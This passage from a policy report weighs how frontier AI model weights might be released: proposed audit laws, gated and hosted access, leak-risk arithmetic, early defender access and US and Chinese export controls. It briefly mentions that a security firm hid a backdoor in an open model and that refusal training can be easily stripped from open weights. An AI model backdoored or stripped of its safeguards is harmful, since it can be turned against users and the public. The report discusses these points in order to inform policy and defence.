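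Measures outside the model also affect the balance. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk from amateurs, though not the risk from models able to help with advanced weapons research. A government that tightened screening would then have less reason to restrict weights.

### Who should judge

Developers know their models best and can test them earliest. They also gain from releasing them, and METR's reviews suggest that even a company that publishes long risk reports may claim more than its evidence supports.

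CAISI has no product to sell, and it has tested both American and Chinese models. But its position is fragile. The executive branch created it, and the Commerce Secretary changed its name and mission in 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June that Congress has never formally authorised it. The draft would have authorised it and provided $100 million a year for three years. Without a law behind it, CAISI can advise against a release but has no power of its own to stop one.

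The third candidate is a licensed private auditor. Under the June draft, CAISI would have certified these auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, then moved the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing them.

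The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would also need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Only those with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. Meta would probably have to hire one, but a start-up like Thinking Machines probably would not, even if it published a more dangerous model. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

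The auditor would have to decide whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Greenblatt attempted this calculation, which requires much more than technical skill. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about how many lives faster research or cheaper software is worth.

The auditor would see unredacted records and report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill thus puts the burden of proof for a ban on the government, much as AI Frontiers recommends,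 and allows a hold about as long as the one in the illustrative calculation.

These provisions suit closed models much better than open ones. The bill usefully treats publishing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment. But it doesn't require the auditor to approve the release first, and the developer may publish its own report on the same day as the weights. Officials could stop a release they knew was coming, but if they learned of it from the announcement, an emergency order would be too late. The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them, not others who have copies. An audit before release would close most of this gap.

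Private auditors have a conflict of interest, because the developer picks and pays them. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing auditors will improve their methods faster than any law could, provided the government holds them all to one public standard. Competition can also reward leniency, as it did among the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill would require the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, and to revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had flagged the failing and the developer had ignored the advice. But the bill also shields auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, since a victim would have to show wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Few firms would take the work without some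 protection, but this much leaves the threat of losing the licence as nearly the only deterrent to lax auditing.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. In October Anthropic gave a small METR team the same access as its employees. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed this but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. An open-weight release is easier to audit in one respect, because the auditor examines a single fixed set of weights and needn't keep up with what happens inside a company.

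The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed its audit requirement in September, the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

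Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes the draft as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. It also relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the draft would make it enormously hard for the government to block a model.

California has moved first, but for now it is preparing a supply of AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology publication, reports that two bills on auditing became law on September 9. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but does not require any developer to hire one. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors before 2029, with rules on independence and record-keeping. From January 1, 2029,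 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

Federal law could still change this. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers related to catastrophic-risk audits, while Trahan's rewrite would override only less strict state laws. Until one of these laws takes effect, an American developer with a frontier model can commission its own tests, decide for itself that they are good enough, and publish the weights.

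## Releasing weights to approved recipients only

A developer that cannot justify publishing a model's weights can keep them and let customers use the model under supervision, or send them to a few organisations it trusts. NTIA uses the term "structured access" for a system for deciding who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other products.

### From online use to downloaded weights

The options run from a service that the provider can switch off to a file that anyone can copy.

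| Option | What the recipient can do | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored online use | Send requests and get answers | Requests and patterns of use | A request, an account or the whole service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train a private version of the model | Also the training data and the modified version | The same, and it can delete the modified version |
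| Access to internals on the provider's machines | Also read and alter the calculations inside the model | Also the code people run and the data they take out | The session and any export of data |
| Weights sent to approved organisations | Run, modify and copy the model on their own computers | Who received the file, and whatever the contract makes them report | Future files and support, but not the existing copy |
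| Public weights under a restrictive licence | The same, for anyone who downloads the file | At most, who downloaded it from the official site | Official downloads, and violators it can find and sue |

Online use leaves the provider with the most control. The provider can monitor and block users, and it can limit how many requests each one sends, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But blocking works only if the provider notices the misuse, and a thief using a customer's stolen access key may look just like the customer.

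Thinking Machines runs Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service. Users bring their own data and control the training, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows more misuse than ordinary online use, but it can still monitor users, keep its guardrails in place and revoke access.

Researchers who study a model's internals need access to its weights, which a provider can give them on its own machines. The provider then has to stop them from copying the weights out, which is easier when the model is large. GLM-5.3 has roughly 700 billion parameters, according to Bloomberg's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 700 gigabytes. If the provider limited outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, copying them would take almost two years.

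A restrictive licence on a public download does little to restrict who gets the weights. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) notes that Hugging Face lets developers require people to register and accept a licence before downloading. This restrains companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but a criminal can register under a false name.

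Thinking Machines proposes using several of these options in sequence. A small group would get online access to the model first, then the public would get monitored access, and eventually the company might publish the weights. Along the way, defenders would get early use of the model to find and patch weaknesses, vetted defenders could fine-tune it into security tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The company stresses that a model need not reach the end of the sequence, and acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence should justify each step or what should halt the process. Without those rules, a developer in a hurry could move to the next step just because time had passed.

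### Why sending a file is different

A developer can end hosted access by stopping the service, but once it sends the weights, the recipient has its own copy. A contract can require the recipient to delete the weights when the agreement ends, but the developer has no reliable way to check, because it cannot see whether a copy remains on a spare disk.

A recipient's circumstances can also change after approval. A careful university laboratory may lose its security staff, a start-up may go bankrupt and sell its computers, or an employee may leave with a copy. With hosted access, the provider can respond the same day it learns of such a problem. Anthropic could withdraw Mythos and Fable in June 2026 because it hosted them. If it had sent the weights to 200 organisations, it would have had to ask each one to stop using them and rely on it to comply.

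Recipients also do not get the safeguards that the provider runs alongside the model, as Microsoft and Nvidia warn in guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Some recipients want the weights only because they can then run the model independently of the provider. A weapons laboratory, for example, cannot send its secrets to a company's servers.

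### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it shared the larger versions with selected outside researchers, who studied how people might misuse them and whether anyone could detect the models' output.

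By November 2019, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, and the result fits both explanations equally well. The episode is better evidence of how long a developer can hold a model back. OpenAI's restriction kept a model of GPT-2's full size from the public for about six months, until two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy in August 2019. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

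In February 2023 Meta released the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence limited to non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, which removed some copies. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops, and a Stanford team had turned the smallest into a chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. In July Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

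The LLaMA leak did not cause a disaster because the model was not dangerous enough, and it led to a lot of useful research. But gating had clearly failed. Meta had checked whether applicants were researchers, which did not show whether they would keep the weights secret.

### Running a gated release

Stricter limits on who receives the weights need rules that cover the file for as long as it exists. Carter and Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, covers AI tools for biology, but most of it would apply to other models. It sorts tools into four risk levels. At the lowest level, anyone may have the full model. At the second, the developer should send it only to identifiable people with a legitimate affiliation. At the third, recipients also need a reason to use the tool, and at the highest they need a specific project that requires it. An example of the highest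 level is a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how variants behave. If the developer hosts the tool and supervises its use, the access conditions of the next level down apply.

The checks also get stricter as the risk rises. For a low-risk tool, a developer would confirm an email address or phone number and look for a link to a relevant institution. For a medium-risk tool, it would also check a government identity document or hold a video call, and look for publications or other signs that the applicant belongs to the scientific community. For the most dangerous tools, it would examine project plans, for example by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows about the work. Even these checks are looser than those DNA suppliers apply to their riskiest orders. Carter and Butchello report that suppliers often want signed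 approval from the customer's biosafety officer for such orders.

These checks all concern the applicant's honesty. A thief could still steal the weights from an honest recipient with a badly protected server, so the developer should set security conditions as well. It could require recipients to encrypt the weights, keep them on machines without an internet connection and limit access to named staff. The developer should also sign the weights cryptographically, as Microsoft and Nvidia recommend, so that recipients can confirm that nobody has altered them. The security company ProjectDiscovery showed that such tampering is possible by hiding a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models, using a public dataset and a rented chip, according to Help Net Security.

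The contract has to cover sharing. Carter and Butchello would let recipients of a low-risk tool pass it on to other legitimate users. At the two highest risk levels, they would forbid all further sharing and suggest a signed agreement instead of a box to click. Developers may also want a clause against removing built-in safeguards. No standard contracts exist for this, and the small organisations that Carter and Butchello interviewed complained about legal fees.

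A contract is of little use if nobody checks compliance. The developer needs the right to audit recipients, including by requesting a list of every copy of the weights, the access logs and proof that former staff no longer have access. An audit can catch carelessness but is much less likely to catch a deliberate secret copy, so a clean audit does not show that the weights are secure.

If the file leaks anyway, the developer can trace the source, cut that recipient off from later models and ask websites to take copies down. Putting a different hidden mark in each recipient's file helps with tracing and may deter deliberate leaks. But two recipients can find where their marks differ by comparing files, and a mark doesn't show whether a recipient leaked the file or had it stolen. More urgently, the developer should assume from the moment of the leak that attackers have the model, and tell software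 makers, hospitals or DNA suppliers what it can do. It should also reconsider whom it has been turning away, because the restriction now excludes only people who are unwilling to use a leaked copy.

### Gated weights in practice

AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, is the clearest working example of this approach. Anyone can download its code, but people must request its weights. On Google DeepMind's application page, *AlphaFold 3*, applicants give their country, organisation and organisational email address, and link to a public page showing that the organisation exists. The company decides at its "sole discretion" and aims to answer within two to three business days. Each file contains a unique identifier tied to the request, and Google may keep records of the download to investigate violations. Recipients may share the weights only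 within their organisation.

Some recipients have to apply the rule more strictly. Boston University tells researchers on its computing cluster that each of them must request and use a personal copy of the weights, and that staff cannot intervene if Google DeepMind refuses a request. A single university may therefore hold dozens of identical copies. Separate copies make each user accountable but also give a thief more places to find the weights.

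The restrictions on who can obtain AlphaFold 3's weights mostly protect a business. Universities, charities, journalists and government bodies are eligible, but companies are not. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* set similar limits for a newer model that analyses DNA. Profit status is a poor guide to whether an organisation would misuse a model. Under these rules, a university laboratory with poor security might qualify even though a vaccine company with excellent security does not. AlphaFold 3's system does show that a developer can process applications quickly and mark each file, which restrictions designed for safety would also require.

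The most tightly controlled transfer of a frontier language model went to a single customer. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the reasoning model o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage van der Weij quotes from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). By August the model was running on a classified network, where researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories share it, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). When the deal was announced, Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI had agreed to have its own researchers with security clearances review how the laboratories used its models.

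Los Alamos already had guards, cleared staff and laws that punish leaks, because it protects nuclear secrets. Very few other organisations could offer the same. The case shows that a developer can hand over frontier weights under strong protection, but it is a poor template for a programme with hundreds of recipients.

Z.ai's restriction is much shorter-lived. In December 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing (2026) announced that it would get Z.ai's new GLM models before their wide release so that it could start compressing them, which normally requires the weights. Multiverse also assesses the models' security and political bias, so the arrangement could reveal problems before the public can download the weights. But its stated purpose is commercial, and it affects only who gets the model first. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, suggests a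 more lasting restriction for the most advanced systems, in which some weights in high-stakes fields might go only to verified users for approved purposes, much as medical databases restrict access today.

### How quickly the risk of a leak grows

A lasting gate has to survive every recipient's mistakes. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one recipient keeps them safe is 0.995, and the chance that all n of them do is 0.995 multiplied by itself n times. So

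chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

Multiplying the exponent by the number of years gives the values for other periods. The table includes five months because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview could.

| Recipients | Leak within five months | Leak within one year | Leak within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 50 | 10% | 22% | 53% |
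| 100 | 19% | 39% | 78% |
| 200 | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

Better security helps, but it has to be very good to offset the risk of adding many recipients. To keep the overall yearly chance of a leak at 5 percent with 1,000 recipients, each recipient's chance would have to be about 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000.

The 0.5 percent figure is only an illustration, and LLaMA's leak after a week suggests that it is much too low for a lightly vetted programme. The calculation should also count the developer among the possible sources of a leak, since it holds a copy too and even leading AI companies struggle with security. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, reports that in October 2026 US authorities charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.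 Former staff told the newspaper that they had warned for years about lax controls.

The independence assumption ignores shared causes of leaks. Recipients may store the weights with the same cloud company or use the same software, so one flaw could expose them all. Suppose attackers have a 2 percent chance each year of finding such a flaw, on top of each recipient's own 0.5 percent risk. With ten recipients, the chance of a leak rises from 4.9 to 6.8 percent, and even with one recipient it is 2.5 percent. Shared causes can also make the formula overstate the risk. If they account for the entire 0.5 percent, so that either every recipient leaks or none does, 100 recipients are no riskier than one. A developer therefore needs to know why leaks happen as well as how often.

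The formula also gives every recipient the same chance of a leak, whereas real attackers look for the weakest recipient. Vetting is therefore useful mainly for finding that recipient. If 99 recipients each have a 0.1 percent chance of a leak within the year and one has a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak is 28 percent. Removing the weak recipient lowers it to 9 percent, a larger reduction than removing half of the others would achieve.

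### Early access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic avoided this problem by keeping the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and giving selected defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model*. In June it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

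By Anthropic's count, the first group of partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* reported that Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, released five times as many patches as usual in its first monthly batch after joining, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*.

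Finding a flaw protects people only once somebody fixes it and customers install the fix. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself said this had become the bottleneck. A published patch can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. So the 10,000 flaws are good evidence that early access speeds up discovery, but much weaker evidence that the world's software was safer by the time GLM-5.3 arrived.

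Anthropic said in June that it expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months. An open model showed the most worrying of those abilities in less than three months. In August Anthropic widened access again by adding Mythos 5, the successor, to its security product, and set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced.

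Would a lead of that length be worth anything if the developer sent out files instead? The leak arithmetic gives a fairly encouraging answer. If leaks arrive at a combined rate of λ per year and the lead would otherwise last T years, the average time before attackers get the model is

(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

With 200 recipients, λ is about 1, and T is 5/12 for a five-month lead. Defenders would keep an average of 4.1 months of that lead, even though a leak within the year is more likely than not. With 1,000 recipients, they would keep about 2.1 months. A restriction that will probably fail in the long run can still be useful if defenders can finish their work before it does. Countermeasures to biological threats may take years, so the three-year column of the table matters more for them, and a developer would do better to keep the weights and offer hosted access.

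### Who gets left out

The strongest complaint about Glasswing is that a private company decided who could defend themselves first. Amazon, one of the launch partners, is also among Anthropic's biggest investors. Security companies with access could find flaws that their competitors could not. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told SC Media that everyone else was "still outside the club". OpenAI made the same criticism while opening its own cyber programme to vetted federal, state and local government bodies. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, that OpenAI should not be the "sole determinants of who gets access", and that defence should not be reserved for the biggest companies. OpenAI still vets its users, so the disagreement is about how many users to approve and who should choose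 them.

Anthropic in effect told the new partners' critics that it had chosen those partners for the damage an attack on them could cause. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the largest number quickly, since a fix at a big software supplier reaches all its customers. But the power company of a country with five million people can hardly meet that standard, however badly an attack would hurt the country's citizens. Those citizens would benefit from patches to the foreign software the company buys, but would get no help with the software it wrote itself. Of the countries that Free Press Journal names among the June additions, India is the only one that is not rich.

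Individual researchers face a similar bias. Carter and Butchello found that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions over newcomers, particularly those in the Global South. An honest researcher may lack an institutional email address or a list of publications. One person they interviewed thought a human should help assess applicants' submissions, instead of leaving it to automatic checks. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to set clear, objective criteria in advance for its own pandemic tools, and discussed the problem with the World Health Organization's African office at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. Published criteria would also help with favouritism, because a rejected applicant could cite them in an appeal, but they would not remove the bias if they reward prestige themselves.

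Many small laboratories would gain little from permission to download a frontier model, because running one is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in 2025 that running DeepSeek v3 took at least $256,000 worth of chips, not counting servers. Cheap or free hosted access would help these laboratories more and carries less risk of the weights leaking, but it leaves them dependent on a foreign company or government. Carter and Butchello report worries that international users would not trust a platform run by the US government, and that some scientists would rather not identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could cost them funding.

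The loss of outside scrutiny is harder to fix. A developer that picks the researchers who examine its model can leave out those most likely to embarrass it. Critics of AlphaFold 3 objected that withholding the code and weights prevented other scientists from reproducing the results, and Google DeepMind gave academics access only after that criticism, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is, and how easily people can remove it, because they could study open weights directly. A small group of approved researchers might have found this too, but probably later. An independent body could choose the researchers, and the contract could guarantee their right to publish without the developer's approval. This would preserve much of the scrutiny, though it would also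 put a few more copies of the weights in circulation.

Restricting weights to approved recipients can also push users to other models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority or it will leave the field to others. Anyone an American developer turns away can download GLM-5.3 the same day, so turning them away prevents little harm once the open model is equally good.

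This is a good reason to give every restriction an expiry date. The developer would announce at the start when it will reconsider the restriction, and would have to produce new evidence to extend it. Defenders would know how long they had to fix their systems, and the developer could not quietly extend a precaution meant to last a few months until it gave its chosen customers a permanent advantage.

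## Restricting recipients by country

A developer that vets recipients looks at each applicant's identity, purpose and security. Governments mostly sort recipients by country, using export controls that they developed for weapons, machine tools and chips.

An export control has four parts. A list describes the controlled item, usually by technical measurements. The rule specifies the countries, people or uses it covers. Anyone who wants to send the item to those countries or people, or for those uses, must apply for a licence. Officials decide each application under a stated policy, such as a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. Exceptions let exporters skip the application for transfers the government considers low-risk.

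Weights fit this system awkwardly because they can be exported without passing through customs. Copying them to a server in another country is an export. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". The government therefore has to rely on the companies that hold the weights, which is realistic at the frontier because there are only a few such companies.

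### The American rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the framework covers chips, but it also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau used compute as a proxy for capability and chose this threshold because weaker models were already available around the world.

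Suppose an American developer trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens and wants to send the weights to a bank in Brazil. Training takes 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the rule's threshold, by the 6ND formula, which also appears in the rule's technical notes. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but collecting and sorting the data does not.

The rule is stricter than the EU's about training on text written by other models. If more than 10 percent of the training operations use unpublished text from a single model, the operations that generated the text count toward the new model's total. If that other model's weights are also unpublished, the operations used to train it count too. A small model trained largely on the output of a closed frontier model would therefore have the frontier model's total added to its own, whereas the EU counts only the operations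 used to generate the text. This closes a gap, although a developer using another company's model might have to guess that model's total.

The developer would then check the exclusions. The rule does not cover published weights. It also excludes models built from published weights, unless the extra training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of a benchmark, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the compute needed to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with less compute than the benchmark is also exempt.

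This last exclusion compares models by compute, although the Bureau presented it as a way to exempt closed models less capable than the best open one, on the grounds that nobody would bother to steal them. If published methods could reproduce the best open model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the exclusion would exempt no model above 10²⁶ operations, even one that performed worse than the open model.

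None of the exclusions covers the developer in the example, so it needs a licence. The requirement applies worldwide, and officials would presume that an application for Brazil should be denied. The main exception is for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 listed places, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights in most of the world if they met security conditions, but not in China, Macau or other countries of concern. Because the exception depends on where a company is headquartered, a French company could receive the weights at its office in São Paulo, but the Brazilian bank could not use the exception to receive them at a branch in Paris.

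The Bureau was this strict because a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model's full capabilities. Approved recipients might also leak the weights, which supports that concern. The rule therefore controlled where the weights were stored but let foreign customers use the model online.

It also used a foreign direct product rule to cover weights trained abroad on advanced chips that depend on US technology. A French laboratory with Nvidia chips could have needed American permission to send its own model to Brazil.

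The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). Companies would have had to start complying on May 15, so the licensing system never had a real test.

### Why publication needed no licence

Under this rule, the developer needed a licence to send the weights privately to a foreign company, but not to publish them. It could have posted them on Hugging Face, where both the Brazilian bank and a military laboratory in China could have downloaded them.

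The paradox comes from the publication exclusion, a long-standing principle that US export controls do not cover most information that is already public. It generally applies to material that anyone can get and share without restriction. The principle makes sense for a published physics paper, because requiring licences for foreign readers would not keep it from them. It works less well for weights that are still secret, because a government might want to review the decision to publish them.

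The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for not restricting open weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being. Small companies, for example, had used open models to build leading translation tools.

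These were reasonable judgements in January 2025, and the Bureau promised to keep monitoring the risks. But the exclusion had no expiry date and no upper limit. If a developer had later published the weights of a model far above the threshold, they would have been exempt immediately, whatever officials then thought of the risks.

The exclusion also penalised gated release. A developer that wanted to send weights to 50 vetted laboratories around the world would have needed licences for many of them, because the contracts forbidding the laboratories to share the weights would have kept them from counting as published. Releasing the weights to everyone would have required no licence. Few companies would have published a valuable model just to avoid an application, because they would have lost the revenue from keeping it closed. The incentive to publish would have mattered most to companies that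 were undecided about openness.

### Orders on closed models in the summer of 2026

In June 2026 the US government went further than 4E091 by restricting who could use a model online. The Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and later lifted the restrictions, according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. A weekly trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed the ban among its headlines on June 22 and the ban's revocation by July 6, so the restriction lasted five weeks at most.

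The Associated Press described a request, which a company can decline, while the Shenzhen bulletin and earlier American reporting described an order. Anthropic went well beyond excluding foreigners and withdrew both models. This was probably because the operator of an online service can see a customer's payment details and where a connection comes from, but rarely knows the user's citizenship. American companies also employ many foreign nationals. 4E091 had avoided part of this problem because its deemed-export requirement exempted people who worked for companies based in the United States or the listed places.

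With GPT 5.6, by contrast, officials approved OpenAI's customers one at a time. This approach can account for things a country rule misses, such as a careless American company or a trustworthy foreign hospital. But it gives customers much less information about whether they will be approved than exporters get from a published licensing rule, which they can check before signing a contract.

Both restrictions concerned closed models. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, points out in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the leading US developers don't publish their best models, so nobody has seen whether Washington would try to stop such a release. Webster thinks the controls on Mythos and Fable suggest that it might.

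### China's Announcement 48

China has more reason to face that question, because its developers supply nearly all up-to-date open models. In July Reuters reported that the Chinese commerce ministry had met AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. According to Transpacifica, the companies reportedly included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The ministries would prohibit six of these outright and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

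The most important entry for open weights would require a licence to export the core technology of a leading model. This includes the weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the source code, the architecture and methods for faster training or use. The entry has three tests:

- the developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
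- the model ranks in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

Sources disagree on how the tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a control on models trained on "important data" that also either have 2 trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which lists the official annex among its sources, treats the tests as alternatives, so a model need meet only one. ChinaTalk and the law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), also treat them as alternatives. The newspaper seems to have merged this entry with a separate one about training data. On the lawyers' reading, Kimi K3 is covered because of its size, whatever data Moonshot used.

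The size test is likely to matter much more than the compute test. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI estimates, reports that no Chinese model released by October 20 had reached 10²⁶ operations, and that the largest training runs used about a fifth of that. But four models had at least 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. One of the Qwen models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active, going by Alibaba's usual naming. Alibaba would have to train such a model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

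Counting total parameters catches the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese developers favour, which a compute test borrowed from the United States would miss. But a developer could avoid the limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. Alibaba seems to be moving toward larger models instead. In September it announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

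The top-ten test is the vaguest. It refers to rankings by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testers and large industry platforms without naming them. The possible measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. A cheap and popular model could qualify without being especially capable, and with several rankings, many more than ten models could qualify. The test would also release models from control once competitors overtook them, as would any threshold that moves with the frontier.

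### Training data and dangerous abilities

Other entries in the draft depend on a model's training data. China's data laws distinguish "core data" from the less sensitive "important data", which regulators broadly define as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft would prohibit exports of models that are trained on core data and provide services, and require a licence for those trained on important data.

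Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes two exclusions for important data. One applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the developer meets three further conditions. The developer must show that the important data did not substantially improve research capability in the field concerned, that the necessary security measures were taken, and that the model does not reproduce the data. These conditions matter more than the percentage because, if regulators count tokens, 0.1 percent of a 30-trillion-token training set is 30 billion tokens, which could hold many sensitive documents. Neither exclusion exempts a model that meets one of the tests of size, compute or rank.

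These entries protect information that a model may have absorbed, even if the original files never leave China. They do not measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, though a few other entries come closer to doing so. Akin reports that the draft would prohibit exports of certain technology for generating malicious code or evading detection, if it could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws would need a licence if they exceeded specified performance levels.

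It is unclear how these entries would apply to a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3, which can build exploits but also does ordinary programming. This could matter a lot because the easier licensing that the ministry promises for open source covers restricted technologies but not prohibited ones. If officials decided that a new model fell under the malicious-code entry, they could block its publication because of what it can do. For people worried about dangerous open models, this entry is probably more important than the 2-trillion-parameter line.

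### Registration and easier licences for open source

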